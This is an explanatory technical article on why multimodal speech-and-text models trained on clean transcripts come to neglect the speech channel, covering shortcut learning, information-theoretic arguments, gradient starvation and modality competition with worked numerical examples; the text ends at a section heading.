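# Why a model trained on clean text and noisy speech can ignore the speech

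## What fused speech-and-text systems are, and what it means to ignore speech

A fused speech-and-text system is a model that takes a recording of speech and a written transcript of the same words and produces one output, such as a translation, an emotion label, a command for a machine or an answer to a question. Engineers build such systems because recordings contain noise and transcripts contain mistakes, and each input can compensate for the other's faults. Each input is called a channel, or "modality" in the research literature.

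A caller orders fifteen boxes, but speech-recognition software transcribes the number as "fifty". The fused system receives both the recording and the transcript, and it books fifty boxes. *Alphanumeric speech recognition*, a guide from Speechmatics, which sells such software, lists "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty" among the usual faults of voice systems in warehouses. It is odder that the fused system used the transcript's number when the recording contained the right one. Whether that counts as a mistake by the model depends a good deal on its training data.

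### How sound and writing become vectors

A neural network computes with lists of numbers called vectors, so both text and speech must first be converted into vectors. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up one vector for each token in a table. A digital speech recording is a long row of measurements, commonly 16,000 a second, with nothing to mark where one word stops and the next begins. A speech encoder, usually a network already trained on many hours of recordings, turns this row into a shorter sequence of vectors. The encoder used in *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (Avila, Rezagholizadeh and Xing, 2023) outputs a vector of 512 numbers every 10 milliseconds. If the caller takes half a second to say "fifteen", the encoder turns 8,000 measurements into about 50 vectors, while the written word takes only one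 or two.

In many large models, the next component is a small connecting layer called the adapter. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the adapter converts the speech vectors to the same size as the text vectors and often shortens the sequence. The speech and text sequences can then be joined end to end as a single input. This arrangement doesn't force the network to use both.

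Fused systems differ in where they combine speech and text. Li (2025), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, distinguishes early, intermediate and late fusion. Early fusion joins the features of both channels (pitch and loudness, say, with word statistics) into one vector before any model processes them. Intermediate fusion gives each channel its own encoder, joins the resulting hidden vectors, and processes them further in the same network. Li calls this the predominant approach in deep learning for emotion recognition. Late fusion runs a separate model on each channel and combines their predictions by a vote or a weighted average. Early fusion works poorly when the channels run at different speeds, while late fusion cannot learn how a tone of voice changes the sense of a word, because each model finishes before the predictions are combined.

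These labels are not used consistently, though. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) describes a system that joins the output vectors of two encoders and calls it "early", but it would be intermediate in Li's scheme.

Late fusion makes it easy to work through the caller's case by hand. Suppose the text model gives "fifty" a probability of 0.98, and the speech model, working from a noisy line, gives "fifteen" 0.70 and "fifty" 0.30. The plain average is 0.64 for "fifty" and 0.36 for "fifteen", so the system answers "fifty" even though the speech affected the average.

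### Cascades, end-to-end models and audio-language models

The older way to process speech is a cascade, which doesn't fuse speech and text. A recogniser transcribes the recording and a second model works only from the transcript, so any transcription error is passed on. *Improving Speech Translation by Fusing Speech and Text* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recogniser that transcribes "I'm delight to be here" as "I'd like to be here", an error the translation model has no way to detect.

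An end-to-end speech model goes directly from the recording to the output, which avoids transcription errors. The drawbacks are that speech varies more than text and labelled recordings are scarce. Avila and colleagues tested speech and text models on SLURP, a collection of spoken commands to a home assistant. Their speech-only model scored 50 out of 100 at naming what the user wanted, while BERT, a language model that read error-free text of the same commands, scored 86. A fused system aims to match the text model's score without the cascade's vulnerability to transcription errors.

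An audio-language model is a large language model that also accepts audio, through an encoder and an adapter. It usually receives a recording and a written question but no transcript, so it is a fused system in the full sense only when someone adds the transcript to the prompt. Even without a transcript, it may work much like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the audio-language model Ultravox with a cascade built on the same underlying language model on sorting news items by topic. When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. A preference for text can therefore matter even in a model that receives only sound, if the model internally converts the sound into something like text.

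### Gold transcripts and ASR transcripts

A gold transcript is a written record that people have made or corrected, and that researchers treat as free of errors. An ASR transcript comes from automatic speech recognition. The standard measure of its quality is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person spoke. In "I'd like to be here" two of five words are wrong, which gives an error rate of 40%. The measure treats all words alike, so hearing "fifteen" as "fifty" in a twenty-word order gives an error rate of 5%, even though it ruins the order. For this reason, *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) uses a separate error rate for sums of money.

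Speech recognisers still fail badly in some conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports tests of current systems on recordings from a distant microphone with several people talking in the background. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems left words out.

Developers so often train fused systems on gold transcripts largely because the data come that way. A corpus for speech translation usually consists of recordings, transcripts and translations, as Yin and colleagues note. For SLURP, annotators labelled written commands, and a hundred people then read them aloud. Once a system is in use, nobody is there to correct the transcripts, so it receives ASR transcripts instead of gold ones. Li cites an experiment by Sahu and colleagues in which an emotion recogniser that used both speech and text lost 4% to 5.3% of its accuracy after this change. Some developers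 leave speech out of the task training altogether. The models in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) learn the task from text. At test time they receive speech, and gold transcripts are used only as an upper bound for comparison.

Avila and colleagues tested a fused system under this change. On a set of simple spoken commands, BERT's score fell from 100 with gold transcripts to 50 with transcripts from an academic speech recogniser. The fused system, which averaged the predictions of BERT and the speech model, still scored 93 with the recogniser's transcripts. The speech model alone scored 95, so with transcripts this poor, the system would have done slightly better without its text channel.

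They also tried training the model further after joining the two channels. This version did a little better than the plain average on gold transcripts and worse on poor ones. They guess that the extra training made the model rely on the text, which was clean during that training.

### What the speech adds

Text gives the words in compact form. Speech also contains the words, along with tone, emphasis and the speaker's identity, mixed with any other sounds the microphone picked up. A model that ignores speech can therefore lose both the information it needs to correct a wrong word and information about how the words were said. The caller's fifteen boxes are an example of the first loss. Much of the recent work on how audio-language models work internally concerns the second, and its findings may not apply to the first, since a model could be good at recovering words from sound and poor at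 recognizing tone.

*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) measured how much a recording helps a model that already has the transcript. Nineteen open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, first with an ASR transcript alone and then with the recording added.

| Type of question | Gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean gain for 19 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, emotion, surroundings | 23.8 points | 8.0 points |
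| Stress, intonation, comparison of segments | 22.6 points | 2.7 points |

On questions that can usually be answered from the words alone, the recording changed average accuracy by little more than a point for either, so a model that ignores speech loses almost no accuracy there. It loses much more on the questions in the table, where Gemini's gains show that the recordings held useful evidence. The open models got far less from them.

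### Shortcuts

What goes wrong in such models is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. One of its examples is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. It had learned the positions, which predicted the right answer in training as well as the shapes did.

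A fused system trained on gold transcripts is in a similar position. The rule "go by the text" fits the training examples, and testing will expose it only if the test set uses ASR transcripts instead of gold ones. Yin and colleagues reported such a shortcut in speech translation in 2023. Under the definition, though, whether the rule counts as a shortcut depends on where the system will be used. Going by the text is fine for translating an archive in which people have checked every transcript by hand.

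### Three meanings of "ignoring speech"

When the system books fifty boxes, at least three different things may have happened inside it.

The difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" may never have reached the model's internal representation, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. To check, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a given fact off those vectors. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) reports such a loss in Phi-4-multimodal, an audio-language model. On recordings of actors speaking the same sentences with different emotions, a probe on Phi-4's encoder picked the right emotion out of four at most 52% of the time, while probes on three other models reached about 70%. Phi-4's encoder did preserve the difference between a question and a statement, so the loss was limited to one kind of cue. A failed probe is good evidence that the information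 is absent, but not proof, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

In the second case, the model encodes the speech information but doesn't use it in its output. Peng and colleagues played Gemma-4 12B pairs of utterances that differed in pitch. A probe on an early layer could tell which was higher 97.9% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe alone can't show that information goes unused because, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) puts it, a high score shows only that the information is available. That requires changing the speech and observing the output. The swap test replaces the recording with one from another example chosen at random, keeps the text the same, and measures the loss in performance.

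In the third condition, speech affects the output until the text contradicts it. The conflict test is designed to detect this. The experimenter supplies speech and text that disagree and records which one the answer follows. Text dominance means that the answer follows the text even though the speech is right. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words and the tone of voice conflict within a single recording. When asked to describe speakers' tone, the model Chroma-4B recognised laughing speech in 51% of cases, against 14% by chance, so the voice clearly had some effect. But for the sentence "Go to hell!" it answered "angry" in all seven speaking styles, including laughter. This is only one sentence, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish it.

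The swap test and the conflict test overlap, because a random other recording also contradicts the text. A model that always follows the text when speech and text conflict will therefore lose no accuracy in a swap test, just like a model in which speech has no effect at all. One way to distinguish these models is to blank out the number in the transcript. If the model then answers "fifteen", speech does affect its output, and the written "fifty" had overruled it. If it guesses, a probe can help show whether the information was missing or unused. Recording probabilities as well as final answers also helps. In the late-fusion example, speech lowered the probability of "fifty" from 0.98 to 0.64, but a score based on answers alone would have shown no effect.

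Peng and Nuchged add a separate fault that looks like neglect from the outside. The model represents the cue but puts it in the wrong category, for example by treating a question as a statement.

Attention, the weight a network gives each input token as it produces its output, is easy to read off but cannot replace these tests. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses "text dominance" in this attention-based sense, meaning that a text token gets more attention on average than a token from the other channel. In the last layers of Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, the ratio of text to audio attention per token was 1.16. It rose to 8.70 when Wu and colleagues repeated the same audio tokens ten times, although the content had not changed. They warn that such figures are not causal measures of a channel's importance, and a high ratio is compatible with any of the three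 conditions.

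## Theory: when ignoring the noisier channel is optimal

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the right answers in the training data. Speech therefore helps a model that combines text and speech only as much as it lowers the loss below what text alone can reach. Information theorists call this gain conditional mutual information. It can be almost zero even for a recording that would be quite informative on its own.

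### What speech adds once the text is there

Let Y be the right answer, T the text and S the speech. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the answer in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0. H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the text, and H(Y|T,S) is what remains for someone who has both channels. The conditional mutual information is the difference:

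I(Y;S|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,S)

How much a recording of a given quality helps the system depends on the transcript that comes with it. When a caller orders fifteen boxes, a gold transcript gives the number exactly, so H(Y|T) is zero and the speech can add nothing. If the system gets an ASR transcript instead, and the caller actually said "fifteen" one time in ten when the recogniser writes "fifty", then a transcript with "fifty" leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A clear recording could remove all of it.

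The link to training is exact for log loss, which most classifiers use. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The lowest average log loss that any model can reach is H(Y|T) with text alone and H(Y|T,S) with text and speech, so the most that speech can reduce the lowest loss is I(Y;S|T). *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves this for any extra input to a classifier. *MinShap* (2026) shows that for this reduction to be zero, under squared error as well as log loss, the probabilities of the answers given the text must stay the same whatever the recording contains.

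If a channel adds nothing to what a model can predict from the other channel, the model can ignore it without doing worse, but it won't necessarily do so. For example, if the recording and the transcript both gave the words without error, a model could use either. Robot models that receive a camera image and a written instruction can similarly ignore the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one such model without instructions and compared it with the full model on four sets of simulated tasks. In three sets, each scene had only one task, and the model without instructions succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for the full model. In the fourth set, the same scene could call for several different tasks. There, the model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts and the full model in 97.4%, so the full model had learned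 to use the instructions where they mattered.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports tests of several robot models with a blank instruction on one of the three easy sets. One model still succeeded 96.0% of the time and another never did, although the scene was enough to identify the task. A blank instruction is unusual input, which may account for some of the failures. Still, it seems that the information argument can show when a model could ignore a channel without doing worse, but that whether the model does ignore it depends on something else.

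### When tone or speaker matters

Even a perfect transcript doesn't settle questions about tone. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to divide the information in two channels into three kinds: redundant information, which either channel provides; unique information, which only one provides; and synergy, which is available only from the two together. For example, a flat tone might be no evidence of sarcasm by itself but strong evidence when the words are "great service". I(Y;S|T) is the sum of the information unique to speech and the synergy.

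*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) estimated this quantity for English sentences from television and podcasts. The researchers trained some classifiers on transcripts and others on audio, then took the difference between the lowest losses the two kinds reached. Speech added 0.20 bits about whether a sentence was sarcastic, out of an initial uncertainty of 1 bit, since half the sentences in that set were sarcastic. It added 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions a sentence expressed and 0.38 bits about whether it was a question.

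These figures depend on the text as much as on the speech. Each classifier received a single sentence, and the text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model. With earlier sentences as context or a stronger text model, speech would probably add less. This is particularly clear for questions. Yadavalli and colleagues labelled a sentence as a question if its transcript ended in a question mark, then removed the punctuation before training. Had they left the question marks in, the text would have determined every label and speech would have added nothing.

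The conditional mutual information is also an average over all transcripts, so rare cases contribute little to it. Suppose that 2% of the training examples have transcripts that don't settle the answer, and that speech adds 0.20 bits in each of those and nothing in the rest. The average gain is then 0.004 bits per example. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that sarcasm is much rarer in real conversation than in their balanced set. If one sentence in twenty were sarcastic, the total uncertainty about whether a sentence is sarcastic would be only 0.29 bits, even without the text or the speech.

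A learner with unlimited data and no limits on its complexity would still gain those 0.004 bits, but for other learners the gain may be too small to matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as a program that compresses its training data. It picks the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode whatever the rule fails to predict in each example. Suppose that a rule which uses tone takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one which doesn't. If it saves 0.004 bits per example, it lowers the total only after 2.5 million examples. The 10,000 is invented, and real networks match this ideal only roughly, but the calculation shows how a model could reasonably ignore tone in a large corpus and then do badly on a test that asks only about tone.

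### A worked example

Numbers make the argument easier to check. Let the right answer be a number y that varies from example to example, with mean 0 and variance 1. The text channel gives y plus random noise of variance 0.01, and the speech channel gives y plus random noise of variance 1. The two noises are independent of each other and of y. The model predicts

ŷ = a × text + b × speech

and training picks the weights a and b that minimise the average squared error. Write v for the variance of the text noise. The average error is then

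(1 − a − b)² + a²v + b²

The first term is the part of y that the prediction misses, and the other two are the noise that comes in through each channel. Call the missing part r, so that r = 1 − a − b. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives a = r/v and b = r. Since a, b and r add up to 1,

r = 1 / (1 + 1/v + 1)

Substituting these weights into the error gives r again, so r is also the lowest error. The three terms in the denominator are the reciprocals of the variances of y, the text noise and the speech noise. Research on perception uses the same rule for combining two senses. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* weights vision and the sense of balance in proportion to the reciprocals of their variances. That version omits the term for y because it assumes no prior knowledge of the answer.

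With v = 0.01, the denominator is 1 + 100 + 1 = 102. The best weights are 100/102, or 0.980, on text and 1/102, or 0.0098, on speech. The error is 1/102. A model that uses only text has an error of 1/101, so adding speech lowers the error from 0.00990 to 0.00980, about 1%.

If the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, speech alone carries 0.5 bits of information about y but adds only 0.007 bits once the text is known. No other rule, linear or not, would get more out of the two channels in this case, so a model that gives speech a hundredth of the weight of text is optimal.

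### Noisy text at test time

Now raise the variance of the text noise to 1 and keep the weights as they were. The error becomes

(1/102)² + (100/102)² + (1/102)² = 0.961

Nearly all of this error is text noise, which the model passes on almost in full. The trained model is now hardly better than one that always answers 0, which would have an error of 1. Using speech alone, with a weight of 0.5, would give an error of 0.5. Refitting the weights to the new noise would put one third on each channel and give an error of 0.333.

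The speech channel is as good as it was in training. Given the noisy text, it could now add 0.29 bits of information about y, some forty times as much as before. But its weight of 0.0098 was set when the text was clean, and a linear rule cannot change it. The example makes it at least arithmetically plausible that clean training text caused the problem in Avila and colleagues' jointly trained system, as they guessed.

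People adjust how much they rely on a cue when it becomes noisier. *Learning new perceptual skills* reports an experiment in which volunteers judged depth from the small difference between the images in their two eyes, together with a second cue. When the experimenters made the difference between the images noisier, the volunteers immediately gave it less weight, even when the second cue was a sound they had only just learned to use. A neural network can also learn to adjust how much it relies on each channel depending on the input, but if the text in its training data is always clean, the data contains no examples of when to do so.

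### Training on clean and noisy text together

One remedy is to include noisy text in training. Suppose that half the training examples have text noise of variance 0.01 and half have variance 1, with nothing to mark which is which. The best linear weights depend only on the average variance, 0.505. The denominator is now 1 + 1.98 + 1 = 3.98. The weights are therefore about 0.50 on text and 0.25 on speech, and the mean error is 0.251.

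If each example is labeled with its kind of text, a model can use the clean-text weights for one half of the examples and equal weights for the other half. Its mean error is then the average of 1/102 and 1/3, or 0.172. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Rule | Error with clean text | Error with noisy text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text only | 0.010 | 0.961 | 0.486 |
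| Speech alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Trained on the unmarked mix, linear | 0.129 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| Trained on the labelled mix | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.172 |

The unmarked mix makes the model much safer with noisy text, but its error on clean text is thirteen times as high as before. A developer who expects nearly all transcripts to be clean might reasonably decide against using the mix. Some developers of speech translation systems do something similar in practice by training on ASR transcripts. In that setting, a recogniser's confidence score might partly replace the label.

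A nonlinear learner can get part of the benefit without a label marking which texts are noisy, because text and speech tend to disagree more when the text is noisy. Suppose the text value is 3 and the speech value is 0. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability that the text is noisy is 99.5%. The best prediction is about 1.0, whereas the linear rule for the mix gives 1.5 and the rule from clean training gives 2.9.

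Marty and colleagues give the general form of this predictor:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,e) p(e|x)

Here x is the whole input and e is the environment it came from, in this example clean or noisy text. The predictor estimates from the input how probable each environment is, then averages the predictions suited to each. It minimises the error on the training mix, but Marty and colleagues warn that it can fail in an environment absent from training.

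On the unmarked mix its mean error is 0.235, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between the linear rule and the labelled one. The speech is so noisy that a moderate disagreement could have come from either channel, and even when the text exactly matches the best guess from the speech, there is a 37% chance that the text is noisy. *Decoding self-motion*, which is about how people combine vision and balance, describes the same limit when it says that a mismatch between two reliable signals is stronger evidence of separate causes than the same mismatch between two noisy ones. A fused system with a poor speech encoder would therefore have trouble learning when to rely less on its text, even if its training data contained many bad transcripts.

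### Correct in training, a shortcut afterwards

The weights 0.980 and 0.0098 are optimal for the training data and remain so as long as transcripts stay that clean. They become a shortcut, in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, only when the reliability of the text changes.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built a similar example to show that more varied training data may not be enough. One input is a cause of y, and the other is a copy of y with noise added. The best weights differ between environments because they depend on how much noise y itself contains. A model trained on pooled data from two environments still gives the copy a large weight, and it fails in environments where the best weight is different. Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for a single rule that is the best one in every environment.

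In the two-number example, one such rule uses speech alone, with a weight of 0.5. Its error stays at 0.5 however bad the text becomes, whereas any fixed nonzero weight on text would eventually do worse if the text noise could grow without limit. But with clean text, this rule has 51 times the error of the trained model. Whether protection against bad text is worth that extra error depends on how often the transcripts will be wrong in use, not on I(Y;S|T). The developer has to estimate that frequency from something other than the training data.

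Text is still informative after its noise rises, and the error lies in how much weight the model gives it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and the choice of definition matters here. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls an input spurious if it adds information to the core input during training but none in deployment. With speech as the core input, text adds 2.84 bits in training and still adds 0.29 bits after its noise rises. So text isn't spurious under this definition, and the refitted model continues to use it.

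### Neglect that this argument cannot explain

The analysis so far compares the best possible predictors with and without access to speech. But training may produce a predictor much worse than the best one, or the model may learn one of several rules that fit the training examples equally well.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training can miss the best predictor. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always gave the right label. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger in scale, and the rest were noise. The best predictor uses only the number that is always right, since the larger one adds no information. The trained model classified every training example correctly, but it relied more on the larger number. When the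 researchers reversed that number's relation to the label, accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

The same can happen to a whole channel. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour video and depth images. The part of the network that handled colour lost 63% of its accuracy when they cut it off from the depth images, while the part that handled depth lost 1% without colour. Balancing how fast the network learned from each channel improved its performance on new gestures, which suggests that the original network had not used all the useful information in the colour video.

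When the gold transcripts determine the answers, speech adds little information about them beyond the text, which is enough to explain why a fused system trained on those transcripts ignores the speech. If using the speech would have substantially lowered the training loss and the model still ignores it, the cause must lie in the training process, for example in gradient starvation or a long unimodal phase.

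## Theory: why training neglects a channel that would help

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, to shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training can therefore fail to reach weights that would make good use of the speech if the steps towards them are too small or come too late. Researchers have worked out several ways this can happen, mostly for networks far simpler than a language model.

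### Gradient starvation

Suppose a fused system has to choose between "fifteen" and "fifty". It computes a score, which is positive for "fifteen" and negative for "fifty". The margin m of a training example is the score if the right answer is "fifteen" and minus the score if it is "fifty", so a positive margin means that the system gets the example right. The log loss on the example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

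and the gradient for any weight w is

−1/(1 + e^m) × (change in m per unit change in w)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the system assigns to the wrong answer. It scales the gradient of every weight, in the speech and text parts of the network alike. At the start of training, the margin m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the text alone gives a margin of 5, the factor is 0.0067, so the signal for learning speech from that example has fallen about 75-fold. At a margin of 10, it has fallen about 11,000-fold.

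Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) show the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with two features, the horizontal and vertical positions of points in a plane. They trained a small network to tell two classes of points apart. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both positions. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes, so that the horizontal position was enough to separate them. A network trained on the shifted points ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not make the network use it.

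A linear model shows how little a network may learn from the weaker feature. Suppose one text feature and one speech feature both always indicate the right answer, the text feature is ten times as large, and both weights start at zero. The text weight grows ten times as fast and multiplies a feature ten times as large, so text contributes 100 times as much to the margin. When the total margin reaches 5, speech has contributed about 0.05. Without the text, this model would give the right answer a probability of 51%. A model trained on the speech feature alone would reach 99.3%, though it would need about a hundred times as many steps. Training the joint model for longer raises the total margin, but the share from speech stays the same.

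*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which already uses the term "gradient starvation", proves a bound of this kind. Training stops once the classifier is 99% confident on every example of a class. If its weights on two features both start at zero, and the second weight grows at most a tenth as fast as the first, then the trained classifier is at most 61% confident on an example that has only the second feature.

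Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens under fairly strict assumptions: there are two possible answers, there are two features that partly overlap across examples, and the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights.

If confident scores are the cause, a penalty on large scores should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still followed colour when shown coloured images without digits, but it had also learned the shapes. The researchers tuned the penalty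 with access to the test images, so the result shows that the penalty can work, but not that a developer could tune it without such images.

Pezeshki and colleagues give the analogy of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. Similarly, once a model has learned to rely on gold transcripts, training may no longer push it to use the noisy speech.

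When text and speech both predict the answer well, the argument that ignoring speech can be optimal doesn't settle whether the network learns text, speech or both. Gradient starvation explains why it doesn't also learn speech as a backup, even though doing so wouldn't raise the training loss. But starvation is severe only when text settles nearly every example, and in that case speech could hardly lower the training loss anyway. If text gives a margin of 5 in 98% of training examples and leaves the two answers equally likely in the other 2%, that 2% still supplies 60% of the total training signal, so the network has a fairly strong signal for learning speech from the examples where it needs it.

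### The unimodal phase

A network can also neglect, at least for a time, a channel that would substantially lower its training loss. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023) worked this out for deep linear networks in *A Theory of Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Learning*. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the worked example with weights 0.980 and 0.0098. But it learns differently from a one-layer model, because the total weight on a channel is a product of the weights in successive layers, and each of these grows in proportion to the others. If they all start close to zero, the total weight grows very slowly at first and then suddenly.

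In the simplest case, each channel has its own branch of two layers, and the network adds the branches' outputs at the end. Zhang and colleagues call this late fusion. Both branches are trained together on the error of their sum, whereas in the late fusion that Li describes, separate models make separate predictions.

The length of the unimodal phase follows from the growth rates. Take one number per channel, and let c_T and c_S be the covariances of text and speech with the right answer. While all the weights are tiny, the text weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to c_T and the speech weights at a rate proportional to c_S. If c_T is larger, the network learns text first. From then on, speech can only help to predict what the text has left unexplained. Its covariance with that remainder is

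r_S = c_S − c_T × c_TS / v_T

where c_TS is the covariance between the channels and v_T is the variance of the text. By the time the network has learned text, at time t_T, speech has completed only a fraction c_S/c_T of its exponential growth. It completes the rest at the rate r_S, which gives the time t_S at which the network learns speech:

t_S / t_T = 1 + (c_T − c_S) / r_S

With many numbers per channel, the sizes of the covariance vectors replace the single covariances.

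Zhang and colleagues simulate a network that learns the sum of two unrelated inputs, y = A + B, where A has variance 4 and B has variance 1. Their covariances with y are also 4 and 1, and the remainder is 1. The formula therefore gives 1 + 3/1 = 4, and the network takes four times as long to learn B as A. After it learns A and before it learns B, its mean squared error stays near 1, although it could reach 0 by also using B.

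Correlation between the channels lengthens the phase. The ratio rises to 5 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 17 at 0.9. Speech and a transcript of the same words are strongly correlated. During the phase, the network also gives A too much weight (1.25 instead of 1 at a correlation of 0.5), because A partly substitutes for the missing B.

In the earlier worked example, the text noise had a variance of 0.01 and the speech noise a variance of 1. Both channels have the same covariance with the answer there, so neither comes first. But suppose the encoder outputs the speech value at half the scale. This makes no difference to the best predictor, which can simply double the weight. It makes a large difference to training:

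| Variance of text noise in training | r_S | t_S / t_T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 102 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 |

Clean text reduces the value of speech and, in this model, also makes the network learn speech far later. With text this clean, the delay barely affects the training error, since speech would lower it by only about 1%, so a developer watching the loss would probably stop training long before the network had learned to use speech.

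#### Why the first channel may be the less useful one

The network learns inputs in order of their covariance with the answer, which grows with an input's scale, so the input it learns first may not be the one that explains most of the answer. Let y = A + 3B, again with unrelated inputs of variances 4 and 1. The covariances are 4 for A and 3 for B, so the network learns A first, but A accounts for 4 of the 13 units of variance in y and B accounts for 9. For the same reason, a network could learn a text channel with large, regular features first, even in a task where tone matters more than words.

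#### Fusion depth and permanent neglect

Zhang and colleagues found that the unimodal phase gets longer the deeper the layer at which the channels meet. The growth equations suggest why. Suppose speech passes through n separate layers, each with a weight v, before it meets the text. Once the network has learned text, each of these weights grows at a rate proportional to v^(n−1). Growth from 0.01 to 1 then takes about 1 unit of time with one layer, 4.6 with two and 99 with three. With one layer, as in early fusion, the shared layers above have already grown by learning text and pass a strong signal to the speech weights, which would explain why early fusion networks show no noticeable unimodal phase.

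In the linear theory, a network with enough data eventually leaves the unimodal phase, in which it uses only text, and reaches the best weights. But a network can ignore speech permanently if it has more weights than its training set can determine. During a long unimodal phase, such a network can fit every training answer from text alone, including random variation unrelated to the text. The training error is then zero, and so is the gradient for the speech weights.

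The formula assumes linear units, squared error and very small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues found that it also holds in some settings for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

### Modality competition

In the linear theory, the data determine which channel the network learns first. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that chance can also determine this. In their network, each channel passes through a single layer of nonlinear units, and the network adds the results to get a score for each of K classes. All the weights start as small random numbers. Each channel usually, but not always, contains enough information to identify the class.

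In the first phase of training, what matters is how strongly the best-placed unit in each encoder responds to the feature that marks a class. Near zero the units respond very weakly, so a unit with a weak response also learns slowly. The response Γ changes at each step roughly as

new Γ = Γ + η × A × Γ^(q−1)

Here η is the step size, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. If q = 3, A is the same for both channels, and text starts at 0.011 and speech at 0.010, then speech is still at about 0.1 when text reaches 1. The ratio of text to speech has grown from 1.1 to about 10.

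The second phase begins once the leading channel gets most examples right. The loss falls and the gradient shrinks for both encoders, so the trailing encoder stays near its starting level until training is almost over. This resembles gradient starvation, but here the random starting weights help determine which feature is starved. A stronger channel is typically more likely to lead, though Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker one has a real chance of leading. The competition is also separate for each class, so one network could rely on text for some answers and speech for others.

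A network trained on both channels can do worse than one trained on a single channel. According to their theorem, the joint network's error is roughly the average of the two single-channel errors, weighted by how often each channel wins. Suppose that text is not enough to classify 2% of examples, speech is not enough for 10%, and text wins for 90% of classes. The joint network then has an error of about 2.8%, compared with 2% for text alone. If the failures were independent, a system that used either channel whenever the other failed would have an error of 0.2%.

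The theorem guarantees only a real chance that the losing encoder, used on its own, has an error of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes that is 10%, whereas random guessing would have an error of 90%. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Huang and colleagues' description of the encoder as close to random guessing.

### Collapse in the fusion layers

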